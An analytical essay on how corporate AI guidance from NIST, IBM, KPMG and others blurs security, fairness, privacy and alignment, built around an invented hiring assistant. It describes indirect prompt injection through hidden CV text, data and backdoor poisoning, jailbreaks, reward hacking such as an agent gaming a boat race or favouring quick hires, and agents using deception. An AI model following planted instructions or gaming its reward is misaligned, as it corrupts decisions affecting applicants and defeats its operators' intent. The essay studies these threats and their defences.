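# How corporate AI guidance mixes the language of security, fairness and alignment

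## Four kinds of AI failure and the words for them

Corporate AI guidance consists of the principles, frameworks and checklists that companies publish about how to build, buy and use artificial intelligence. Much of it has "responsible", "trustworthy" or "secure" in the title, and much of it puts several different problems in one list: attacks on AI systems, and AI systems that treat groups of people unequally, give away personal data or pursue goals nobody intended. A label that covers several problems with different causes, tests and remedies is an umbrella term. Organization theorists have studied such terms in other fields. They can be useful, but they can also draw money and attention to the wrong problem, or leave readers unsure who the attacker is and what is being attacked. It is hard to judge which of these happens with AI without first separating the problems, and an invented example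 does that better than definitions alone.

### One hiring assistant, four failures

Suppose an employer buys a hiring assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The assistant reads and scores CVs, sends the best ones to a recruiter and answers applicants' questions. In its first month, four things go wrong. One applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV to rate the candidate as outstanding, and the model follows it. The assistant sends the recruiter 30% of applicants from one group and 21% from another. When an applicant asks about the salary range, it reveals what another applicant earns, along with that person's name. It also gives higher scores to people who look likely to accept an offer at once, whether or not they would be good at the job, because the vendor rewarded it during training for filling vacancies fast.

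| Failure | Cause | Test that would find it | Who can fix it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction (security) | An applicant who cheats, and software that mixes CV text with the model's orders | Hide text in sample CVs and see whether the outcome changes | The vendor's engineers | Keep CV text apart from instructions |
| Unequal selection rates (fairness) | A criterion that tracks group membership, such as an unbroken work history | Compare selection rates by group | The employer, who knows what the job requires, with the vendor | Drop the criterion, or show that the job needs it |
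| Another applicant's salary (privacy) | The assistant can open every applicant's file | Plant fake records, then ask for them as an ordinary applicant | The vendor for access, the employer for what it stores | Limit each conversation to one file; stop collecting salaries |
| Preference for quick acceptance (alignment) | A reward for speed | Score pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of availability | Whoever set the reward | Reward something closer to a good hire |

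Anyone who ran just one of these tests would probably miss the other three failures. But a failure in one row can also affect another. If people who can start on Monday are more common in one group than in the other, the reward for speed will also produce unequal selection rates, and work on the fairness row won't help until somebody changes the reward.

Computer security specialists traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data, integrity means nobody can alter the data or the system's behavior without authority, and availability means the system works when its users need it. The white text is an attack on integrity because it corrupts a ranking. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside a document.

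Some job applicants hide instructions to AI in their CVs. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times story, opens with a British recruiter who turned a CV's text black and found a line telling ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found such hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ.

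Their study also shows that a security specialist writes down a threat model before testing anything. The model sets out who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting. Here the attacker is an applicant who wants a better ranking. The applicant controls every element of the PDF and knows that employers screen by machine, but cannot see or query the particular system. One of the team's two detectors follows almost directly from this model. It compares the CV as a human would see it, captured as an image, with the text a machine would extract, and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not check whether the hidden text had swayed any hiring decision. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, did check, using synthetic CVs with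 nine ways of hiding text, and counted an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed. Filters that looked for suspicious text still let 16.7% of attacks through, while keeping the CV in a separate channel from the instructions stopped every attack. This is one benchmark by one researcher, and its results apply only to those nine methods.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats or affects groups of people. US employment law separates disparate treatment, where an employer treats people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than another. The hiring assistant's figures concern impact. Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70, and the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb that a ratio under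 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then validate the procedure as job-related and consistent with business necessity, so the ratio alone does not settle whether the difference is justified. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Guidelines are broad enough to cover AI screening. If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in seven with 100 applicants in each group, and almost never with 1,000 in each.

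The legal basis for this test is changing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act's employment provisions, plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines, and its agenda projected final action for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the Guidelines, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). They would therefore still have a reason to compute the ratio, but less official guidance on how to act on it.

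Privacy means proper limits on collecting, inferring, using and disclosing personal information. In the salary case it overlaps with confidentiality, and a security engineer would see the same bug. But an assistant might also infer from a two-year gap in a CV that the applicant has been seriously ill, and mention this to the recruiter. That is a privacy failure even though the recruiter has every right to open the file and no secret has leaked to an outsider, so stricter access controls would not prevent it.

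Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend, so a complete definition has to name those people. The hiring assistant gave its vendor the speed it asked for but did not give the employer the good employees it wanted. Even a perfect match with the employer's wishes would not guarantee a good result, since an employer may wish to keep out anyone over fifty. Some researchers have developed this point into a general argument that alignment is not the same as safety.

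### Accident or attack

The best-known way to sort these words is by whether anyone intended the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The receiver can use a checksum, a short number computed from the message, to detect whether noise has garbled it. But a checksum is useless against a person who rewrites the message, because that person can compute a new one. Detecting the forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key.

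This is a good argument for keeping the two kinds of test separate. Running thousands of ordinary CVs through the hiring assistant gives the vendor a solid estimate of its selection rates, but very little information about what a determined cheat could do. Vocabulary also matters in practice, because a team that hears "safety" and builds checksums has not protected against forgery.

The division into safety and security works less well for sorting all four failures. Lin and colleagues put both bias and misaligned objectives under safety, though the two need different tests and often different people to fix them. They put the privacy of patient data under security. But the applicant who learned a rival's salary had asked an innocent question, so by their definitions that leak was an unintended failure and belongs under safety.

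Misuse causes the most trouble, and Lin and colleagues concede that it often lies where security and safety meet. For example, a recruiter might ask the assistant which applicants are likely to become pregnant within a year. The recruiter is an authorized user, exploits no vulnerability, and gets exactly the service the software provides. The harm is deliberate, but nobody has attacked the system. Labeling the case security or safety would send it to people who look for intruders or malfunctions, respectively, and neither group would find anything wrong. The employer needs a rule about permitted questions and somebody to enforce it.

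What looks like an attack can also be unintentional. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. Their files would be the same as a cheat's, affect the ranking in the same way and need the same engineering fix, but the fair response to these applicants would be quite different.

The meaning of "prompt injection" also varies. Strictly, it means instructions that make a model act against the wishes of its operator or user. Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of the hidden passages contained no explicit instructions, only material such as lists of skills, but they still count these as injections. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, applying the term to subtle self-promotion that adds no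 new qualifications but aims to influence the model, a definition that many ordinary CVs might meet.

### How the labels grew

The meaning of "AI safety" has widened a great deal. According to Lin and colleagues, the concern dates from the mid-2000s and centered on hypothetical machines far more capable than people. The phrase caught on more widely around 2015, apparently in part because it sounded more respectable than talk of human extinction and could also cover self-driving car crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, was about accidents in machine learning and treated security as a neighboring field. Researchers who worried mainly about very capable systems with the wrong goals increasingly called their subject "alignment" instead.

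Governments then took up the word. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, describes "AI safety" as an umbrella term for political initiatives from 2023 on, with no consistent definition in research or regulation. It notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The field began with accidents, but by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey for governments, also included malicious use. The next month, experts told Axios that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but they disagreed about what AI safety means (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*).

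Companies also needed a term for their own conduct. In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles after employees protested against a military contract, and Microsoft adopted six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft opened an Office of Responsible AI the following year. "Responsible AI" became the usual corporate name for such programs, while "trustworthy AI" spread through European Union guidelines and, later, technical standards. Microsoft's list already mixes the terms, pairing security with privacy and safety with reliability, and it does not mention alignment by name. The "responsible" label may extend so easily to new problems because it describes the company rather than the hazard, and a responsible company should presumably deal with any problem AI causes.

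### Two safety institutes change their names

In 2025, by contrast, two governments narrowed a label. The UK and the US had each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. On February 14 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

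Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much about bias, and that was the defense. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. Critics remembered the launch differently. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* cited a 2023 promise by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, of research on everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told the newspaper it was unclear whether there was still any plan to address the dropped harms.

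Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) responded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. This is a better defense than the claim that nothing had changed. A team that knows about bioweapons and hacking is not obviously the right one to examine selection rates, and the table above gives a reason to divide the work. But this defense works only if the other programs have the staff and authority to do their share, which Kyle did not show in the letter.

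Another worry was that "security" leaves out AI systems that fail without an attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared focusing only on misuse to vetting the pilot and ignoring the airplane. (It also noted that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.) Kyle partly met this objection too, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not ignore them. The institute therefore kept at least some alignment problems, although its name now suggests attackers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, had almost the opposite fear, warning in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems for military use before they were ready.

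The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists duties that include developing voluntary security standards, testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and resisting burdensome regulation abroad. It doesn't mention bias, and the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both to hold systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them. Others were relieved, including Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the core mission continuing under a new name (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards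 and Innovation*).

The center has since changed its name again. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center, now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with duties worded almost exactly as they were in June 2025. The center's practice has changed far more than its duties, in ways that neither the new name nor the list of duties shows. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

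### Four questions for every framework

Corporate guidance calls for the same caution, because a heading is weak evidence of what an organization does. The sample in the following sections aims at contrast and does not represent companies in general. It takes in a voluntary government framework from NIST, advice to business customers from IBM, the large consultancies and the research firm Gartner, a scheme from the network company Cisco that combines security and safety, the policies of leading AI developers on severe risks, and companies' rules on which reported flaws they accept. Quotations come from the organizations' own documents. For claims about what such guidance achieves, independent studies carry the weight. Four questions apply to each framework:

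- What does it group together? A heading that joins privacy to security, for instance, may cover the leaked salary and miss the inferred illness.
- What cause of harm does it assume? The candidates include an attacker, a flawed design, an authorized user with bad intentions and a badly chosen goal.
- What test does it require, if any? "Ensure fairness" is not a test, while a comparison of selection rates is one.
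- Whom does it make responsible? For the hiring assistant the answer might be the vendor, the employer or the recruiter, and a duty that falls on all of them equally may in practice fall on none.

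## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary government guide for organizations that build, buy or use AI. NIST published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress, and many companies start from it when they write their own guidance. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organizations, including private companies, contributed over 18 months. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as applying mainly to the private sector. Microsoft organizes its responsible AI program by the framework's four functions. Others have built on NIST's later companion document about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1* incorporates that document into an AI governance framework for the financial industry, and Secure Controls Framework's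 *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) matches it, item by item, to a catalog of controls.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Governing is part of the other three, and means deciding who is responsible for what, how to make decisions about risk and when to review them. Mapping means working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, and should give the organization enough knowledge to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measuring means testing the system, and managing means acting on the results, for instance by recalibrating the system or taking it out of use.

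An employer using the hiring assistant described earlier would make someone responsible for it, record that its purpose is to find good employees, run the tests for hidden text and unequal selection rates, and then decide whether to keep it. The employer might also do only some of this, since NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and lets organizations choose the parts that suit them. Customers who hear that a company "follows the NIST framework" therefore learn little about which tests it ran.

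Companies that want a certificate use ISO/IEC 42001 alongside NIST's framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organization runs its AI work. The online reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* describes it as the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. The certificate covers the organization's procedures, so it doesn't show that a particular hiring assistant is fair or secure.

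### Seven characteristics, separately defined

NIST's umbrella term is "trustworthy". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) divides it into seven characteristics, each with its own definition and, under the measuring function, at least one line of its own. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job consistently. The people behind it are open about it and answer for it, and others can understand how it works and what its output means. The remaining four characteristics bear most directly on the problems in this field:

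| Characteristic | NIST's definition | What the measuring function asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" that endangers life, health, property or the environment | A demonstration that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance and that the system "can fail safely" |
| Secure and resilient | Secure systems "maintain confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by preventing unauthorized access and use; resilient ones "withstand unexpected adverse events" or changes | A documented evaluation |
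| Privacy-enhanced | Respects "norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity, and dignity" | A documented examination of privacy risk |
| Fair | Deals with "concerns for equality and equity", such as harmful bias and discrimination | A documented evaluation of fairness and bias |

The framework keeps the concepts it groups together distinct, but defines some much more precisely than others. Its definition of "secure" is specific enough for a security engineer to start testing against. NIST acknowledges that standards of fairness are harder to define because perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It also warns that a system with less bias may still be unfair, for example if its predictions are balanced across groups but people with disabilities cannot use it. NIST sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, none of which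 requires prejudice or intent, whereas much of the security discussion assumes an attacker.

The right-hand column matters more than the definitions. Of these four characteristics, only safety comes with a result that the system has to achieve. An employer that computes a selection ratio of 0.70 and files it has done what the fairness line asks. (The safety bar is also lower than it looks, since each organization sets its own tolerance for risk.)

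NIST's framework covers some of the cases that are hard to classify. Its account of privacy includes information that a system infers about people, such as an assistant's guess that an applicant is ill. Its account of resilience extends to "abuse or misuse", which covers a recruiter who asks which applicants may become pregnant, though a security team may still overlook what authorized staff type.

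NIST calls deciding whether AI suits a given purpose, and how to use it responsibly, the "joint responsibility of all AI actors". That wording seems to allow the duty to fall on nobody. In the framework's Govern function, NIST partly addresses this by asking each organization to document roles and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. This clarifies responsibility within the employer more than between the employer and the vendor.

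### Trade-offs

NIST defines each characteristic separately but doesn't think an organization can manage them in isolation. Its discussion of trade-offs cites privacy techniques that make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. In the hiring case, an employer that blurs applicants' ethnicity to protect their privacy might no longer be able to compute a selection rate for the smallest groups.

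Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, report that systems optimized to resist manipulation may also be less accurate and produce less fair outcomes. They suggest comparing designs using Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A design can be ruled out if another resists attacks better and is at least as accurate. The remaining designs form a frontier, where improving either measure means worsening the other.

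Analyzing a tradeoff narrows the choice, but NIST acknowledges that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff", which depends on the values at stake. Still, an organization has to measure security and fairness separately to discover that it is trading one for the other. A single trustworthiness score would hide the tradeoff, which is perhaps the best practical argument for keeping the definitions separate.

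### One risk in two documents

The companion document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies the framework to generative AI and is usually called the generative AI profile. It lists twelve risks:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confident falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
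- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- the value chain, meaning components from outside suppliers

NIST named each risk after its "outcome, object, or source", so the list mixes problems with their causes. A footnote groups the risks instead by malfunction, misuse and effects on society, and data privacy appears in all three groups.

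Vassilev and colleagues start from the attacker instead, classifying each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These make up most of a threat model. They exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Some of the co-authors work at Cisco, which rates the taxonomy in its own framework.

Data poisoning, or tampering with the data from which a model learns, appears in both documents. In the profile it gets a short paragraph under information security, next to prompt injection and AI-assisted hacking. A manager would learn from it that poisoning exists and that somebody should ask about it, but would have little idea what to test. Vassilev and colleagues separate several kinds:

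- Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, and ordinary measures of accuracy usually reveal it.
- Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen cases, so overall accuracy may look fine.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. A test set without the trigger would miss it.

Poisoning can also target a whole subpopulation. Suppose somebody with access to the hiring assistant's training records marks qualified applicants from one group as unsuitable. The assistant then selects fewer people from that group, and the gap shows up in a comparison of selection rates. The usual fairness remedy, dropping a criterion that tracks group membership, might do nothing because the tampered records cause the gap. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against and cite a theoretical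 result that limits defenses against subpopulation poisoning. The partial measures they list include access controls on training data and checks on where the data came from.

A reader who relied on the profile could easily miss this connection. NIST tagged each of the twelve risks with the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it affects. Harmful bias is tagged with fairness and validity, and information security with privacy, safety, security and validity, so neither entry carries both the fairness and security tags. The taxonomy, in turn, excludes datasets skewed by accident because no attacker is involved. It states that work on attacks is neither a complete solution to any one characteristic of trustworthy AI nor a subset of it, and that relating the two more precisely requires further research.

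### Where alignment appears

NIST does not list alignment among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI or the twelve risks in its generative AI profile. It uses the verb "align" in its everyday sense. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains that responsible AI practices can help align decisions about a system's design and use with intended aims and values, which concerns the conduct of the people in charge. The generative AI profile, published in July 2024, covers only risks with an existing evidence base and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, though NIST said that updates might add more.

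The framework nevertheless covers part of the problem under other names. In the definition NIST uses, validation confirms that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. An employer that wrote down "find good employees" as the requirement and checked the results would catch a hiring assistant that favored people who could start on Monday. Under safety, NIST also recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended functions. In both cases, people compare what the system does under expected conditions with what the organization intended. A model that behaved well only during testing would therefore pass validation.

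The attack taxonomy uses "alignment" in a technical sense. It lists "misaligned outputs" among integrity violations, in which an attacker turns a system from its intended objectives toward the attacker's own. "Safety alignment" is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get around such restrictions. In both uses, the danger comes from a person, and the intentions that matter are those of the people who built or run the system. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result that connects alignment to security. If a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompts will bring that behavior out. Alignment training that makes the behavior rare without removing it therefore leaves a vulnerability for attackers to find.

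### The order to delete

On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to revise the framework. According to a notice above the online edition of the NIST summary, the revision is meant to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In August 2026, more than a year after the order, the notice still described the revision as in progress, and the text below it was still the 2023 version. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for businesses published that March, reports that NIST's draft cybersecurity guidance for AI also describes the framework as under revision. The reference page that mentions ISO/IEC 42001 reports finding no announced date for a draft.

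NIST has meanwhile been adding to its work on security. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a draft Cyber AI Profile connects the AI framework to NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, and planned "overlays" will adapt its standard catalog of security controls to generative AI and to AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. The overlays were expected in the second half of 2026. NIST can expand its security guidance without revising what it says about fairness, because the framework already defines and lists security separately.

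The same separation should make items easy to delete, and some are. An editor could remove the line on environmental impact from the measuring function without changing the lines around it. Workforce diversity has its own category under the governing function, but only one of the category's two items calls for a diverse team. The other calls for clear roles in the human oversight of AI systems, and deleting the whole category would remove that too.

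The order's effect on fairness is harder to predict. The order does not name fairness, but NIST's definition of it mentions equity, and references to bias are scattered through the framework. Some of the substance might remain under another heading, since NIST's passage on accuracy suggests breaking results down by segments of the data, which is close to comparing selection rates. In the 2023 text, neither the summary nor the chapter on the seven characteristics mentions misinformation or climate change. The generative AI profile covers misinformation at length under information integrity, but the order, as NIST reports it, names only the framework.

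Separately defined parts seem easier to delete than merged ones, although one unfinished revision is weak evidence. Their deletion is also easier to notice, because anyone can compare the two versions and see which line is missing, whereas a company that promises only "responsible AI" in its policy can stop comparing selection rates without changing the policy's wording. A deletion at NIST also doesn't automatically reach the companies that borrowed from it. The Secure Controls Framework issued its mapping to the 2024 profile eight months after the order, and a company that has copied the fairness line into its own procedures will keep it until someone there removes it.

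## Responsible AI advice from IBM, the consultancies and Gartner

IBM, the large consultancies and the research firm Gartner, unlike NIST, sell AI software, consulting or both. They also publish free guidance for businesses deciding how to manage AI. It ranges from introductory articles to a catalog of risks with accompanying software and a list of controls that an auditor could check.

### IBM's line between safety and security

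IBM's *What is AI safety?*, an introductory article for businesses, separates safety from security in almost the same way as Lin and colleagues do. IBM writes that "AI safety aims to address inherent issues and unintended consequences", while AI security protects systems from external threats. The article later lists seven safety measures, including bias mitigation, robustness testing, explainable AI, human oversight and "security protocols" such as encryption and access control. It therefore also treats security as a means to safety, after first defining the two as distinct.

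That is defensible, because a hiring assistant isn't safe in any useful sense if applicants can rewrite its rankings, and a business that worked through the whole list would at least do something about each problem. The individual measures are harder to defend. IBM's "robustness testing" includes adversarial testing, stress testing and formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification), with the aim that models "perform as intended". For the hiring assistant, an adversarial test would mean hiding text in CVs, whereas a stress test might mean sending it ten thousand ordinary CVs in an hour. A vendor could run only the stress test and truthfully report that it had done robustness testing, without having checked whether hidden text changes the rankings.

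IBM's article describes AI safety research as a shared effort and lists developers, technology companies, governments and nonprofits as responsible for AI safety. It leaves out the businesses that buy AI, such as the employer in the hiring case, although it seems to be written for them.

### The AI Risk Atlas

IBM's AI Risk Atlas, an online catalog that grew out of a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board, is much more detailed. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, explain that IBM wanted "a shared vocabulary when discussing AI risks", a way to spot risks that nobody could yet measure, and help in deciding which risks matter for a particular use. They sort the risks by whether they come from the training data, the use of the model (inference), the output, or non-technical matters such as missing documentation. IBM has since added a category for AI agents. *The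 Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for AI audits that also has an agent category, presents this as still unusual among major taxonomies of its kind.

The Atlas sorts risks by origin, so data poisoning and data bias share a category because both begin in the training data. This is an advantage, since its readers are more likely to connect the two than readers of NIST's generative AI profile. The entries still distinguish their causes. Poisoning requires "an adversary or malicious insider", while data bias comes from historical and societal prejudice in the records.

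The Atlas covers most of the hiring assistant's failures. Its definition of prompt injection includes manipulating the "information" in a prompt as well as the instructions, so it would cover the hidden lists of skills that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs. The leaked salary is a case of exposing personal information. Unequal selection is "decision bias", in which a model's decisions unfairly advantage one group over another, though the definition includes no ratio or threshold. The guess about an applicant's illness fits less well, because the Atlas mostly treats inferences about people as attacks on those whose data was used to train the model.

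Some of the Atlas's definitions overlap. In the 2025 paper, the entry for "extraction attack" opens with the definition of an attribute inference attack, which has its own entry with nearly the same wording. A security team and a vendor could both use the Atlas and still mean different things by "extraction".

Before the Atlas, IBM's researchers had released separate open-source toolkits for fairness, explainability, adversarial robustness, privacy and uncertainty. The Atlas puts these subjects in one index, and a companion set of tools links that index to other organizations' catalogs and to possible remedies.

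IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a demonstration of those tools, shows how this works for toxic output. In a run from November 2025, IBM's own entry lists no detector or recommended action, but it links to NIST's entry for dangerous, violent or hateful content, which has thirty recommended actions. A manager who knows only IBM's name for the problem can therefore find NIST's name and the actions listed under it. The links also provide part of a threat model. For an evasion attack, in which somebody slightly alters the input to make a model err, the labels record a human cause and deliberate intent, but not the attacker's goals or capabilities.

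### Alignment as acceptable output

The white paper from IBM's ethics board, *Foundation models* (2024), groups several risks under "value alignment": badly prepared training data, retraining a model on poor output, toxic output, and dangerous advice given without enough information. The online Atlas adds others, and IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI* places language that leads to physical harm under the same heading.

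The output risks in this group concern what a model should not say. Testers can look for them by collecting answers and counting the bad ones, and a filter can block some of them. Alignment, in the sense of what a system pursues, is a separate problem. The hiring assistant that favors people who can start on Monday may still write polite and accurate messages that a toxicity filter would not flag. The Atlas entry closest to its fault is probably "unrepresentative data", whose definition includes data that "does not measure the phenomenon of interest".

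Other companies have a plainer name for much of this group. The same IBM demonstration links toxic output to the categories of ShieldGemma, a Google model that screens text and images. Those categories belong to a group called "content safety". A buyer would expect a filter from that name, whereas "value alignment" could suggest that somebody has checked the system's goals.

Articles on IBM's website use "alignment" even more broadly. In *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?*, Gomstyn and Jonker write that leaked secrets, offensive messages and a chatbot's recipe for chlorine gas led to greater emphasis on alignment. Preventing the recipe is a matter of refusal training, but better access control alone may be enough to prevent a leak.

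Jonker and Gomstyn also use the other meaning of alignment in *What is AI alignment?* (2024), where they describe how an OpenAI agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting targets for points and never won the race. Like the assistant rewarded for speed, the agent did what its reward encouraged rather than what its developers wanted. But Jonker and Gomstyn also count a hiring tool as misaligned because it learned to prefer men from the records of a mostly male workforce, which conflicts with "the human value of gender equality". By that definition every unfair system is misaligned, and perhaps every harmful one. That definition also obscures a difference between the two cases, since the boat's developers did not get what they wanted, while the hiring tool might be faithfully reproducing its employer's past preferences. Jonker and Gomstyn ask whose values should prevail but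 leave the question open.

The Atlas's section on agents comes closest to addressing unintended goals. IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, updated in May 2025, covers agents that apply "learned goals inappropriately to new or unforeseen situations" and agents that use deception to achieve a goal, so IBM's sense of value alignment extends beyond bad language. The entry also includes agents that select tools in a biased way and people who use an agent for purposes it wasn't built for. Finding misapplied goals requires tests in unfamiliar situations, finding biased selection requires comparing the agent's choices, and addressing misuse requires a rule about permitted uses, but the entry doesn't suggest any of these measures.

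### KPMG, from "robust" to a red team

Among the large consultancies, KPMG publishes both a short statement of principles and a detailed set of controls, so readers can trace a term from one to the other. Its current Trusted AI framework (KPMG, 2026) lists ten "ethical pillars": accountability, data, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, security, sustainability and transparency. Security means managing AI so that it "safeguards against bad actors, misinformation or adverse events", which covers attackers, falsehoods and accidents. Fairness means managing AI to "mitigate bias and promote inclusive engagement for all people". Privacy means complying with legal requirements. This is narrower than NIST's definition, and its requirements depend on where the client operates.

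KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI*, a guide to AI risks and controls, is organized by the same ten pillars. It includes the US firm's version of the security pillar, which opens with the words "Robust and resilient practices". The guide lists adversarial attacks as a risk in the pillar's AI security category. One control for that risk is to perform "penetration tests and/or 'Red Team' exercises" on the AI system and its environment, and to deal promptly with whatever they expose. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system.

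"Robust" does lead to a test, but the "and/or" matters because a penetration test of the servers might find nothing while applicants kept hiding text in their CVs. The client still has to write the threat model and decide what counts as a successful attack. KPMG ends the guide with five worked examples that turn a general control into a specific procedure, none of them about security.

KPMG gives more concrete advice on prompt injection. It recommends wrapping outside content in a special markup language, handling it in an isolated environment, and checking every exchange between the model and its sources. This resembles the separation of CV text from instructions that stopped every attack in Barach's benchmark. Oddly, KPMG lists the control for detecting prompt injection under safety, with the controls for hallucinations. If a client gave each pillar to a different team, one team would block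 these attacks and another would watch for them, which could work well if the two teams communicated.

Under fairness, KPMG calls for periodic assessments against a tolerance that the client sets in advance, and for checks before and after launch on how accurately the system handles data about subpopulations. KPMG doesn't name a fairness measure, so an employer could compare error rates and find them equal across groups, yet still select one group at 70% of the other's rate if its records rated that group as less qualified on average. The guide's only worked example for fairness tests staff rather than the AI system. Everyone who builds AI systems takes a training course once a year and has to score at least 85% on a test afterwards.

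KPMG also puts "misalignment" under fairness, where it means a conflict with the organization's cultural and ethical values. It recommends consulting a diverse group of people and having them test the model. An example under accountability has a better chance of catching the assistant's preference for quick acceptance. Every quarter, the system's owner compares a sample of its output with performance and risk indicators. Variances beyond a threshold must be resolved within five business days, and the system is taken out of use immediately if there is a major discrepancy. This works only if the employer picks the right indicator. An employer that tracked how quickly it filled vacancies would conclude that the assistant was performing very well.

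Even a legal term as familiar as "copyright infringement" can mean different things at different firms, so two managers who agree to address it could be planning to protect different people. In IBM's Atlas, the term refers to the risk that a model will reproduce somebody else's protected work. KPMG's guide places it under security, where it mainly means loss or theft of the client's own intellectual property.

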